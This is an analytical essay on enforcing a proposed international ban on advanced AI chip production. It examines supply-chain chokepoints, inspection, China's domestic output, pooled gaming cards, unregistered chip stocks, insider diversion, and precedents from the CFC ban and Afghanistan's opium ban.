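Three firms make nearly all HBM. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix earned 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding), according to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) gives examples of chips for inference (running finished models) that use ordinary phone memory instead of HBM, though chips built for training still need HBM.

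A packaging plant then joins the processor to its memory. TSMC does much of this work itself, and firms such as ASE and Amkor do some of the rest. Manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron put the finished chips into servers at sites in many countries, using much less specialised equipment.

| Step | Leading firms in 2026 | Effect of a halt at this step | What inspectors could check |
|---|---|---|---|
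| Design | Nvidia | Small, because fabs could reuse existing designs | Very little, since files are easy to copy |
| Lithography machines | ASML for EUV | Prevents expansion, but existing machines keep running | Sales, locations and servicing |
| Processor fabrication | TSMC | Stops most new AI chips | Wafers, printing patterns and finished processors |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Stops nearly all new chips for training | Memory stacks made and shipped |
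| Packaging | TSMC, with ASE and Amkor | Leaves processors and memory unassembled | Parts going in and chips coming out |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron and others | Small, because the work can move elsewhere | Serial numbers of installed chips |

The best places to impose a halt are therefore the processor fabs and the HBM plants. Packaging plants are a useful place to check compliance, because processors must be joined to their memory there.

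### What inspectors would count

If production continued under MIRI's agreement, inspectors would follow each chip from the fab to the data centre. Scher and colleagues compare this with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which inspectors watched the gates of former missile plants and could weigh or X-ray vehicles large enough to carry a missile. They concede that chips are harder to monitor, because inspectors can tell little about what a chip can do by looking at it. Chips are also small enough to carry out in a bag, so inspectors would depend on accurate counts inside the plant.

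A count of new chips would begin with wafers. A standard wafer has room for about 60 processors the size of the one in an H100. Some come out defective, and the share that works is called the yield. Suppose a fab processes 10,000 wafers, enough for 600,000 processors, with a true yield of 70%. If its managers report 60%, they can record 60,000 working processors as scrap.

Conspirators who diverted processors from a chip factory would still need memory. An H100 uses five HBM stacks, so 60,000 of them would need 300,000 stacks, which come from a different company and usually a different country. The conspirators would have to falsify the memory maker's records as well as the factory's, then find a packaging plant willing to falsify its own. Inspectors who compared all three sets of records would have a good chance of noticing a diversion that large, but they could miss a few hundred chips,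 which would fall within the records' normal error.

Accurate wafer counts do not prevent diversion if the buyer is secretly acting for someone else. Huawei, a Chinese electronics group under American sanctions, obtained thousands of advanced wafers from TSMC through another Chinese company, Sophgo, according to *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), an analysis of how Chinese chipmakers evade export controls. Each wafer would have room for about 60 H100-sized processors. An inspector at TSMC could have counted every wafer correctly and still approved the shipment, because the buyer was lawful on paper.

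Monitoring would be cheap compared with the value of the chips. Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, guesses that Plan A's rules would raise chip prices by a few per cent. He argues that AI chip factories would be easier to regulate than factories for addictive medicines because there are fewer of them and larger companies own them. But chipmakers would have to let foreign inspectors see some of their most valuable trade secrets, and Scher and colleagues count leaks of such secrets among the risks of their plan.

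### Closing or converting the fabs

A production ban makes the inspectors' job simpler in one way, because any new AI chip proves a violation and they don't have to establish whether its buyer was genuine.

Stopping production is difficult because the same fabs make other things. The Tribune reports that orders for AI servers filled TSMC's most advanced lines in the second quarter of 2026, while Apple's orders for new iPhones also raised TSMC's sales. Closing the lines altogether would stop the phone chips too. TSMC would also lose its revenue from advanced chips, which made up part of its roughly $40 billion in total sales that quarter. Krueger accepts these losses in his plan to dismantle the industry.

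Governments more concerned about the supply of phones would convert the fabs to make phone chips rather than close them. A converted fab keeps its lithography machines, its staff and most of its suppliers. To change products, it mainly swaps the masks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer of a chip, and it could return to making AI chips by swapping them back. It would therefore be hard to tell from outside whether a fab was obeying the ban.

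Even a small violation would matter. A fab that secretly used 1,000 wafers a month for AI chips could make about 360,000 H100-sized processors a year, even at a 50% yield. Large fabs process 100,000 wafers a month or more, so the secret production might be 1% of the total. For that reason, the fallback ban in MIRI's draft still needs inspectors inside the fabs.

Inspectors could tell AI chips from phone chips by their large amount of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and their circuits for multiplying matrices, the main calculation in AI, as the notes on If Anyone Builds It explain. An AI processor is also usually several times larger than a phone's. A designer could disguise it by splitting it into smaller pieces that a packaging plant joins later, so inspectors would have to watch packaging too. HBM is easier to police because phones and laptops do not use it. Its makers could go back to producing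 ordinary memory, and inspectors could seal or destroy the equipment that stacks memory chips into HBM.

Under MIRI's agreement, the duty to accept monitoring ends once inspectors have satisfactorily overseen a plant's closure or conversion. This is reasonable for a plant that has lost its machines, but it would work badly under a full production ban, because inspections of a fab that still makes advanced phone chips would have to continue for as long as the ban did.

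### China's own production line

Nvidia's current AI chips depend on EUV machines, which only ASML can build. China's SMIC makes AI chips without them, using older lithography equipment that takes more steps and wastes more chips. A ban therefore could not safely rely on halting ASML and TSMC alone.

There is no official total for Chinese output, but several figures suggest its size. Huawei says customers have deployed more than 1,000 of its "super-nodes", large machines built around its Ascend 910C chip (City News Service, *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up*, 2026). A full super-node holds 384 of these chips and has about the computing capacity of 300 H100s, so 1,000 of them would equal about 300,000 H100s. Huawei's count covers everything installed so far, and some of the chips may come from wafers it obtained from TSMC.

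DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips at one data centre, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. By Huawei's specifications, each is about half as fast as an H100, so 160,000 would equal about 80,000 H100e, a sixth of what Epoch thinks smugglers brought into China in 2025. A smaller firm, Iluvatar CoreX, has doubled its shipments to ByteDance, TikTok's developer, to 100,000 chips this year, according to The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). Chinese firms are therefore probably supplying several hundred thousand AI chips a year. If China stayed outside a ban, that would be more than enough to supply a black market.

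Memory limits how fast this can grow. The United States restricted sales of advanced HBM to China in December 2024, and Chinese chipmakers have since turned to grey-market suppliers, who charge several times the normal price. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, has sent out samples of its own HBM, but only 20 to 30% of what it makes is usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, The Standard reports. As of late November 2026, no Chinese company produced HBM in volume, according to Tom's Hardware.

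A universal ban would also cut off this grey market by closing the HBM lines at SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. A Chinese fab that defied the ban could use existing memory or salvage some from old chips, though MIRI's agreement forbids salvage without permission. Once that memory ran out, the fab would need HBM from CXMT. This bottleneck may not last, because CXMT expects limited production by the end of 2026 and an expansion in 2027. A plant for packaging HBM, with a capacity of about 30,000 units a month, is also due in Shanghai at the end of 2026.

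Production in China could continue without preparation, since the lines are already running, but it would be hard to hide for long. Foreign governments know where SMIC's large fabs are, and Patel and colleagues used satellite images to show new fabs going up next to others on the American Entity List. At one SMIC site, an automated overhead track carries wafers between a listed building and an unlisted one that is allowed to import foreign equipment. The two work as a single fab, although the rules treat them as separate. Inspectors would therefore need access to neighbouring buildings as well as the declared one. Beijing might refuse to admit them or run a secret fab of its own, but either would be a state's decision rather than smuggling.

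### Restarting a fab in secret

Private criminals might instead reopen a closed fab. If its machines were still in place and its former engineers returned, the fab might restart within months, and the first wafers would then take roughly three months to go through the hundreds of production steps. Restarting would take longer if inspectors had removed the machines, because the owners would have to replace equipment that few companies sell.

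A private group making chips would also need continuing outside help. Patel and colleagues estimated in 2024 that if the United States blocked all foreign equipment and servicing for restricted Chinese fabs, those fabs would be severely handicapped within six months, or might stop working altogether. The estimate was part of an argument for tighter controls, and Chinese toolmakers have had two years since then to improve. Even so, a private group would have far less support than SMIC and would probably run into trouble sooner.

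Building a new line takes longer still, even with government money and no need for secrecy. SwaySure, a Chinese memory company founded in March 2022 with state investment, had not finished its first fab by November 2026. Another Chinese firm, XMC, started building a line for 3,000 HBM wafers a month in February 2024, and nobody has confirmed any production there. Secrecy would add to these delays, because the builders would have to buy equipment through intermediaries and recruit from a small group of specialists whose current or former employers the authorities already watched.

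Older fabs are a less obvious risk. Many fabs around the world can match the process Google used to make its first AI chip in 2015. That chip was good only for running models, and about 21 of them would equal one H100 in 8-bit arithmetic. It used ordinary memory, so a halt to HBM would not have prevented its production. A corrupt manager at a fab that makes car or television chips could perhaps slip an order for similar chips into normal production. The buyer would get slow, power-hungry hardware without having to build anything.

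### Pooling graphics cards

Gaming computers contain graphics cards that can also run and train AI models, and every proposal except perhaps Krueger's would leave these cards on sale. Manufacturers sell tens of millions of them a year, though most are much slower than the fastest card. Unlike the stock of old AI chips, the supply of these cards would keep growing after a ban on AI chips.

Gaming cards are surprisingly good value for their raw speed. Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 5090, does about a fifth as many 16-bit operations per second as an H100 and had a list price of $2,000 when it came out in 2025. About 75 of them match the raw speed of 16 H100s and cost around $150,000, compared with $500,000 for the H100s. In practice the cards perform worse than this comparison suggests, because each has less than half the memory of an H100 and much slower connections to other cards. Large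 models have to be spread over many cards, which then spend much of their time waiting for data from one another.

Alexander calls the economics of combining small chips "punishing". He points out that the largest successful "decentralized" training run, which used chips in different places, reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, even with proper AI chips. This is good evidence that people couldn't secretly train a leading model on scattered home computers, but weaker evidence that smaller projects would fail. The largest training runs now exceed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and 0.1% of that is 10<sup>23</sup>, ten times the level at which MIRI's agreement requires inspectors' approval. Filling a warehouse with graphics cards would also avoid the slow internet links between homes. Running an existing model would be even easier, since a modest one fits on a few cards.

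Buying gaming cards would be the quickest way to start getting around a production ban. A small group could buy 75 cards within weeks without attracting much notice. Larger projects would be easier to detect, because shops and distributors would notice the orders and the electricity company would notice the demand. Matching 10,000 H100s would take about 47,000 top gaming cards, which would draw about 27 megawatts at full power, nearly four times as much as the H100s.

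Governments could also make the cards less useful. In October 2023 Washington extended its export controls to the RTX 4090, Nvidia's best gaming card at the time, which set a precedent for counting the fastest cards as AI chips. Manufacturers would then design products just below the new limit, as Nvidia did with the H20. Plan A is open to capping production of consumer hardware in general, or requiring designs that cannot train AI, if output looked likely to reach twice its present level. Alexander expects output to reach that level in the mid-2030s at current growth rates.

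### What happened with CFCs

The closest precedent for a worldwide production ban is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out gases that damage the ozone layer. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. Industrial countries agreed to stop making nearly all CFCs by the start of 1996, but developing countries had until 2010.

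For several years the gases were therefore scarce in some countries and plentiful in others, much as AI chips are today. Smugglers brought CFCs into the United States and Europe from Russia, which had missed its deadline, and from countries such as China and India, where production was still lawful. Estimates of the trade in the mid-1990s ran as high as 20,000 tonnes a year. Importers often labelled new CFCs as recycled, because trade in used gas remained legal. This history supports the claim that a partial ban creates smuggling. It also suggests that under the fallback ban on AI chips, which would leave a lawful second-hand market, sellers could pass off newly made chips as used.

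After 2010 no country could lawfully make CFCs for ordinary use, which removed the main source of smuggled CFCs, but illegal production then appeared. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka and colleagues (2018) used air samples from remote stations to track CFC-11, a gas used to make foam. Its concentration fell only about half as fast after 2012 as before. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, and concluded that somebody was probably making the gas again. They cautioned that changes in atmospheric circulation might account for up to half of the apparent rise.

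*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby et al., 2019) attributes at least 40 to 60% of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, mainly to the area around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Measurements in South Korea and Japan showed that eastern China emitted about 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. Production was probably larger than emissions, because foam made with CFC-11 holds much of the gas for years.

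China tightened enforcement after the discovery. By 2019 global emissions were about 18,000 tonnes a year below their 2014–2018 average, according to a later paper by Montzka and colleagues. At its peak, the rise had been less than 5% of global emissions in the late 1980s, so the ban still removed the great majority of the trade, though it did not by itself end production.

AI chips would be much harder to make in secret than CFC-11. A CFC-11 producer needs two common industrial chemicals, carbon tetrachloride and hydrogen fluoride, and a fairly simple plant that a small company can afford. Foam makers can use the product as it is. A secret producer of advanced AI chips would need a fab full of specialised machines, a source of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and a packaging plant, and it would have nothing to sell if any of these failed. Advanced chipmaking has no equivalent of the small workshops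 that evaded the CFC ban for a few years. The nearest thing would be a diverted order at a fab that still made other chips.

Illegal CFC production was easier to detect than illegal chip production would be. Leaked CFCs collected in the atmosphere, where scientists could measure them from thousands of kilometres away without permission from the country responsible. Fabs also release unusual gases, but lawful fabs making phone chips would release the same ones, so the gases alone would not identify an illegal fab. Even with atmospheric measurements, about six years passed between the start of the rise in CFC-11 emissions and the paper that revealed it. A converted fab that secretly made 1,000 wafers a month for that long could produce about two million processors, provided it could also find the memory for them.

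## How many existing chips would stay unregistered

Even if every fab closed tomorrow, the black market could draw on existing chips. The number available would depend on the size of the world's stock and the share that the authorities fail to register. Outsiders can estimate the stock fairly well, but they have little evidence about the share that would stay unregistered.

### The size of the stock

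Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e) by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If installation takes three months, only about 16 million H100e were running by then, or about 12 million if it takes six. The other 4 to 8 million were in server factories, warehouses, lorries and half-finished data centres.

As a rough check, the 660,000 H100e that Epoch AI thinks smugglers took into China are about 3% of the world's stock, which implies a world total of about 22 million. Both totals come from Epoch's data, so their agreement shows only that Epoch's figures are consistent with each other.

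Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind these totals, covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It leaves out smaller designers and still counts retired chips, but sales have grown so fast that old chips make up little of the total. It also leaves out the makers' unsold inventory. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia alone held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025. An authority would have to register any finished chips in that inventory.

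The stock of AI chips is much larger now. Epoch expected it to roughly triple again in 2026, as it had in 2025, though a note to the same article gives a range of two to three times. Growth in that range would bring the stock to 40 to 60 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2026.

The projection can also be checked against data centre capacity. Epoch AI has mapped 96 data centres with 15.1 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. Four of the largest average about 1,080 H100e per megawatt, and at that rate all 96 would hold about 16 million. In September 2026, when the map had 86 sites, it covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At that share, the world total in operation would be about 37 million H100e, or less if the smaller sites have older chips. This is close to the low end of the projection, as expected, because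 the count excludes chips awaiting installation.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI calculates that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share alone at about a quarter. The table converts the published shares into H100e, and subtraction gives the last row.

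| Owner | H100e at the end of 2025 | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 25% |
| Meta | 2.3 million | 11% |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle | 6.9 million | 35% |
| CoreWeave, a specialised AI cloud company | 0.85 million | 4% |
| xAI, an AI developer now part of SpaceX | 0.55 million | 3% |
| Chinese companies, from lawful sources | 1.1 million | 5% |
| Holders of chips smuggled into China | 0.66 million | 3% |
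| Everyone else | 2.6 million | 13% |

A large cloud company already keeps an inventory of its chips, because its accountants depreciate them over several years, its lenders may hold them as collateral, and its engineers need to know which ones have failed. To hide 100,000 chips, the company would need everyone who bought, installed, powered and repaired them to stay silent.

Google and Amazon are even easier to check, because they use chips they designed themselves and did not sell to outside customers before 2026. Google's chips come to almost 4 million H100e. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates that Amazon had probably deployed 2 to 3 million of its Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025. Each Trainium2 is about two-thirds as fast as an H100, so the midpoint of that range is about 1.7 million H100e. Together, the two companies' chips made up more than a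 quarter of the world's stock, and they had never passed through a dealer.

The last row of the table consists mostly of Nvidia chips, which often reach their owners through server makers and distributors. The owners in that row include dozens of AI cloud companies, projects backed by national governments, and Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100e. CoreWeave has cited an estimate that it is larger than the next 15 specialised AI cloud companies in the United States and Europe combined. If so, those 15 own less than 850,000 H100e in total, and at least 1.7 million belong to smaller cloud companies, cloud companies in other regions, or owners that are not cloud companies.

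Smuggled chips would be the hardest to register. The seller's records end at a front company, and the current owner may have to admit to an illegal purchase to register them.

Ownership figures do not show where the chips are. American cloud companies have data centres in many countries, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not break its figures down by country. An authority would have to compare each company's worldwide list of chips with the declarations of each country where the company operates.

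### Building the inventory

Sales records would be the most useful documents. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of them from chip designers, distributors and server makers, then comparing them with what owners declare. The records would give the authority the total number of chips sold. By subtracting the chips it had registered and those it had seen destroyed, it could work out how many chips were missing before it knew where they were.

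Access to chipmakers' records would settle some large disagreements. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 AI chip production range from 200,000 (US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis). You et al. suggest that the lower figure may count only chips made entirely in China. Without Huawei's records, an authority could not tell whether several hundred thousand chips were missing or had never existed.

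Sales records are weakest after the first sale. A distributor may know only that it sold 50 servers to a company that has since closed. Inspectors would have to trace each batch through later owners, some of whom kept no records.

Large data centres are hard to conceal. Epoch AI has no legal power to demand information, but it finds them through company announcements, news reports, other databases, social media and satellite images. Governments could also use planning files, customs records and searches. However, companies had announced many of these sites themselves, so Epoch AI's success is weak evidence of how well outsiders could find sites that owners were trying to hide.

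Electricity use helps to find clusters in the same range of sizes. CoreWeave's disclosures imply that each H100 draws about 1.5 kilowatts once its share of the server and network is included, so a cluster of 10,000 needs about 15 megawatts and a substantial grid connection. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting aluminium smelters to check that nobody has converted one into a secret data centre. Sixteen H100s, which fill two servers, need only about 24 kilowatts, roughly what three or four electric cars draw while charging at home, and no electricity company would notice that in a factory. Chips in storage use no power, so the 4 to 8 million H100e awaiting installation at the end of 2025 would not have appeared on any meter.

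The drafters accept that small clusters will take longer to find. Their timetable starts with the largest sites, and they rate each method by the size of cluster it can find. The ratings are their own judgement, because nobody has tried the methods on this scale.

| Cluster size (H100e) | Target for registration | Approximate power draw | Methods the drafters rate "very useful" within a country |
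|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 15 MW | Compulsory reporting, sales records, inspections, satellites, interviews |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 1.5 MW | Compulsory reporting, sales records, inspections, interviews |
| 100 | Day 100 | 150 kW | Compulsory reporting, inspections, interviews, compensation, sting operations, black-market monitoring |
| 16 | Year 2 | 24 kW | Compulsory reporting, compensation, sting operations, black-market monitoring |
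| 1 | Never | 1.5 kW | None |

The Year 2 target falls well after the agreement's 120-day deadline, evidently because many states are expected to be late with the smallest clusters. These clusters matter most for a black market, though they hold only a small share of the world's chips.

Compulsory reporting appears in every row but the last, yet it depends on the owner's honesty. The other methods for small clusters depend on somebody disclosing the chips or selling them. Under the agreement, whistleblowers would get legal protection and, if necessary, asylum. The drafters also considered paying whistleblowers, but worried that governments would see this as bribing their citizens to betray them. Whistleblowing works best against big operations because they need electricians, cooling engineers and programmers, while one person can run two servers.

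Foreign inspectors could not make up for this. The agreement allows at most 20 challenge inspections (visits to suspected secret sites) per country per year, and the host has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Officials may search vehicles leaving the site during that time. These inspections are a reasonable way to investigate a suspected government data centre, but local police would have to look for the small clusters.

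Software updates could help a little. Chip makers could bundle location tracking with security fixes that owners want, but an owner who wished to stay hidden would not install the update.

An amnesty with a buy-back would reach people whom inspectors could not. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, buying all 2.6 million H100e in the "everyone else" row would cost about $80 billion. Governments could afford this, given that companies were on course to spend close to $1 trillion on AI chips and data centres in 2026. But owners will wait if they expect a better offer next year or a black-market price above the government's. If governments lowered their price every month and prosecuted remaining owners after the last offer, owners would have a reason to sell early.

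### What the authority would miss

In the MIRI post on covert projects, Aaron Scher guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100e would stay unregistered, but adds that nobody knows. That is 0.05 to 2.5% of the stock at the end of 2025. The range allows for chips hidden before the agreement and for gaming cards that people have pooled and modified.

The low end is hard to reconcile with the smuggling figures. If smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by then, the authority would have to find more than 98% of them to miss only 10,000, even if it found every other chip in the world. To miss fewer than 500,000, it would have to find about a quarter. Scher and colleagues themselves think smugglers have taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

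Making separate assumptions for each group of owners shows more clearly what the total depends on. The percentages below are illustrative and exclude chips that a government hides on purpose.

| Owners at the end of 2025 | H100e | Missed, favourable case | Missed, middle case | Missed, unfavourable case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five big American firms, CoreWeave and xAI | 15.6 million | 0.02% (3,000) | 0.1% (16,000) | 0.5% (78,000) |
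| Chinese companies, lawful chips | 1.1 million | 0.5% (6,000) | 2% (22,000) | 5% (55,000) |
| Everyone else | 2.6 million | 1% (26,000) | 5% (130,000) | 15% (390,000) |
| Holders of smuggled chips | 0.66 million | 15% (99,000) | 50% (330,000) | 80% (528,000) |
| Total | 20 million | 134,000 | 498,000 | 1.05 million |

The middle case is at the top of Scher's range, and smuggled chips make up two-thirds of it. The result therefore depends mostly on how well China can trace chips that its own companies bought on the black market. The Chinese government has more power to trace them than any foreign inspector, and it might have a reason to do so if it had agreed to the ban.

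Scher's guess also assumes that owners are allowed to keep using their chips. Krueger's plan would give owners more reason to hide some, so the unfavourable column fits his plan better unless the buy-back price is generous.

### Hoarding before the ban

Governments would need months or years to negotiate a ban, and some buyers would hear about it and stock up before it took effect. In 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese firms were stockpiling high-bandwidth memory from Samsung ahead of expected American restrictions.

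The best time for a hoarder to divert chips would be before they were installed. In 2025 the stock grew by about 13 million H100e. If 1% of a similar year's deliveries disappeared on the way to buyers, 130,000 H100e would be missing before inspections began. A hoarder's warehouse of uninstalled chips would look much like a legitimate one, because storing chips before installation is normal in this business. Epoch estimates that even CoreWeave, which loses money on every idle chip, had about 70,000 H100e waiting for electrical capacity at the end of 2025.

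Governments could start tracking chips before the ban. Scher and colleagues want states to locate clusters above 1,000 H100e in advance and to send staff to the largest data centres on the first day to prevent the removal of chips. Serial numbers from the last year of deliveries would be especially useful, because a missing new chip is worth more than a missing old one. The harder problem is that preparing to register chips would warn their owners, just as news of the treaty would.

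Even if nobody hoards chips, delay increases the number that go unregistered. The next table applies the two ends of Scher's range, as percentages, to a stock assumed to double or triple each year. Epoch expects this growth for 2026 but warns that spending may grow more slowly afterwards, so the last row is an extrapolation.

| Ban takes effect at the end of | World stock (H100e) | Missed at 0.05% | Missed at 2.5% |
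|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 million | 10,000 | 500,000 |
| 2026 | 40–60 million | 20,000–30,000 | 1.0–1.5 million |
| 2027 | 80–180 million | 40,000–90,000 | 2.0–4.5 million |

The share missed might fall as the stock grows, because the five largest owners have been gaining share. But the number of chips held by everyone else has still grown. The total at the end of 2024 was about 6.7 million H100e, so even if everyone else still had 37% of it, as in early 2024, they held only 2.5 million. A year later they held 5.8 million. Tighter export controls could slow the growth of the smuggled stock, in which case the highest figures in the table would be too high.

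### How fast hidden chips would wear out

People often say that AI chips last only a few years. Epoch AI says the typical lifespan is probably three to six years, and elsewhere calls the exact figures "a matter of controversy". In 2024 Tom's Hardware quoted an unnamed Google architect who said heavily used chips last one to three years. In their 2025 accounts, Google and Microsoft spread the cost of servers over about six years, and Meta over five and a half.

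Most of these figures count both chips that physically fail and chips that are replaced by newer models, and a production ban would end that replacement. Under a ban, an H100 that a company would otherwise have scrapped in 2029 could still be among the best chips anyone could buy.

Scarcity already keeps older chips in use. The price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, when supply was tight. Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre that xAI opened in 2024, although newer chips were on sale. Epoch assumes that CoreWeave will retire no chips in 2026 because customers still want its older ones.

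Under a ban, only physical failure counts as attrition, and there is little public evidence on how often chips fail. The most cited record comes from Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which reports 419 unexpected stops during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the stops, and faults in their high-bandwidth memory caused another 72. If each of those 220 faults had destroyed a chip, 1.3% of the chips would have been lost in 54 days, or about 9% a year.

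That figure probably overstates permanent failure, because the log counts interruptions, and some of the chips may have worked again after a restart or repair. If a quarter of the faults were permanent, the rate would be about 2% a year. The chips were also new and running close to full power on a single task, and the log cannot show how reliable they would be after eight years.

Later field data suggest that failure rates depend on how heavily chips are used. In *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2025), Kokolis and colleagues followed two Meta clusters of A100 chips for 11 months. One had 6.5 failures per thousand server-days and the other had 2.3. Technicians also replaced chips about three times as often in the first cluster, and the researchers suspect that its heavier workload was the reason. A black-market owner who ran chips gently could expect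 a lower failure rate than Meta's busier cluster.

*Story of Two GPUs* (Cui and colleagues, 2025) covers two and a half years on Delta, an American research computer with 1,056 A100s and H100s. The H100s had memory errors about three times as often per chip as the A100s, but their other critical hardware was more reliable. The study recorded errors, most of which do not permanently disable a chip. None of these sources directly measures the share of chips that are beyond repair after five or ten years, which is the figure an authority would want.

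How long a hidden stock lasts depends heavily on the failure rate. If 20% of chips failed each year, half would be gone in about three years. At 9% it would take a little over seven years, and at 2% about 34. The 34-year figure is unrealistic because solder joints and other parts wear out, so the failure rate would rise as the chips aged. Titan, an American supercomputer that ran for almost seven years with 18,688 Nvidia processors, is some evidence of this. Its operators had to rework the processors three times, once because of faults in the circuit boards. They could get replacements from the manufacturer, an option the owner of unregistered chips would not have.

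Such an owner could make many repairs without the manufacturer. Fans, power supplies and network cards also fail, but they would stay on sale because ordinary servers use them. If a processor fails, the owner could take one from another broken server. Failed HBM is much harder to replace because it sits in the same package as the processor. In July 2025 Reuters found about a dozen small firms in Shenzhen that repaired Nvidia AI chips, many of them smuggled. One firm said it could repair up to 500 chips a month. Scher and colleagues propose that governments buy broken chips, partly to keep them away from such firms.

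Idle chips hardly wear if they are kept dry and clean. A group with 10,000 unregistered H100s could run 5,000 and keep the rest as spares. The hoard would last about twice as long but do half as much work at any one time. A seller waiting for prices to rise would pay little more than warehouse rent to store chips.

### What happened to Afghan opium

Afghanistan's opium trade shows how existing stocks can affect supply after production stops. In April 2022 the Taliban banned opium poppy cultivation in the country, which had been supplying most of the world's opium. The ban came during the harvest, and farmers could still sell that year's crop. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) tracks the results in its yearly *Afghanistan Opium Survey*.

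| Harvest | Poppy cultivation (hectares) | Opium production (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 233,000 | 6,200 |
| 2023 | 10,800 | 333 |
| 2024 | 12,800 | 433 |
| 2025 | 10,200 | 296 |

Afghan opium cultivation fell by 95% in one season and stayed low, but supply to buyers abroad fell by less. UNODC estimated that Afghanistan held 13,200 tonnes in stock at the end of 2022, more than twice that year's harvest, and that this might meet demand for Afghan opiates until 2027. On that estimate, final customers would not feel the ban's full effect for about five years.

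The price of opium still rose, from about $100 a kilogram before the ban to more than $1,000 around the end of 2023. In 2025 it averaged $570, 27% less than the year before, although the harvest had shrunk again. Continued sales from stocks could explain the fall in price, but growers in other countries and a shift to synthetic drugs could also have contributed.

The high prices rewarded anyone who had stored opium, mostly at the expense of farmers who had none left to sell. A chip ban would similarly reward people who hoarded chips. It would also make a buy-back more expensive with each month that governments waited.

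The big cloud companies own most of the world's AI chips and would find it hard to hide them, whereas Afghan opium traders were used to storing an illegal product. In the middle case above, about 500,000 H100e would stay unregistered, roughly as many as Epoch thinks smugglers took into China in 2025 alone. Relative to yearly trade, that reserve is much smaller than Afghanistan's opium reserve. But opium can be used only once, while a chip that works this year will usually work next year too. The hidden chips would keep supplying computing time until they broke or somebody found them.

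## Diversion by insiders from registered sites

In the middle case above, the authority would register about 19.5 million of the 20 million H100e that existed at the end of 2025. After production stopped, these would be by far the largest source of chips, and thousands of people would have access to them through their work. If insiders stole 0.01% of them in a year, the black market would gain about 2,000 H100e. It would gain about 20,000 at 0.1% and almost 200,000 at 1%, which is more than Epoch estimates smugglers brought into China in 2024. There seems to be no public figure for how many AI chips staff steal today, so any rate is a guess.

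The big smuggling cases under export controls relied on purchases, which can supply far more chips than a dishonest technician could steal. A ban would close that route and raise the price of the remaining chips. The price of opium rose about tenfold after the Taliban's ban, and a similar rise would make an H100 worth about $300,000, which is several years' pay for many of the people who handle one.

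Scarcity would also make lawful owners more careful, because a cloud company that could not buy replacements would have a strong reason to notice if a working chip went missing. No one would have as strong a reason to keep track of chips awaiting destruction.

### Where custody is weakest

A chip in a running server is fairly safe from diversion, because the owner's software shows when the chip stops responding. The risk rises when a chip leaves the server. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that technicians on Delta, the American research computer mentioned earlier, replaced about 0.45% of its GPUs a year. At that rate, about 90,000 of 20 million chips would come out of their servers every year, even if nobody sold or moved any.

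| Stage | Who has access | Why theft is easier |
|---|---|---|
| In use | Technicians, managers, guards | Large sites have many staff, and one lost chip resembles a fault |
| Storage | Warehouse staff | Chips without power cannot answer a location check |
| Transport | Drivers, freight agents, customs officers | Several firms hold the chips in turn |
| Repair | Workshop staff | Working and broken chips look alike, and parts come and go |
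| Destruction | Scrap firms, certifying inspectors | Nobody looks for a chip after its destruction is on record |

MIRI's agreement has rules for most of these stages. Inspectors may watch any transfer, and the sending country, the receiving country and the agreement's technical body must agree on the route, custody and receipt of international ones. However, owners may move chips in an emergency and report it afterwards. This exception is sensible when a building floods, but a dishonest manager could use a small emergency as cover for diverting chips.

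In *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how such agreements might fail, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) accept that stealing chips in transit gets easier when a buyer needs only a few. They still think tracking would work, because inspectors follow each chip individually. They examine technical feasibility and assume that the parties carry out the measures successfully, so their study does not settle what happens when the people tracking the chips are corrupt.

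The destruction of chips needs the strictest supervision. Scher and colleagues would have officials watch it and issue a certificate for each batch. A false certificate would be especially valuable to a thief, because it would permanently remove chips that still exist from the register. Having American and Chinese inspectors sign each certificate together would help, since each side would want to catch the other cheating, but it would help less if a bribe were large enough to win over both.

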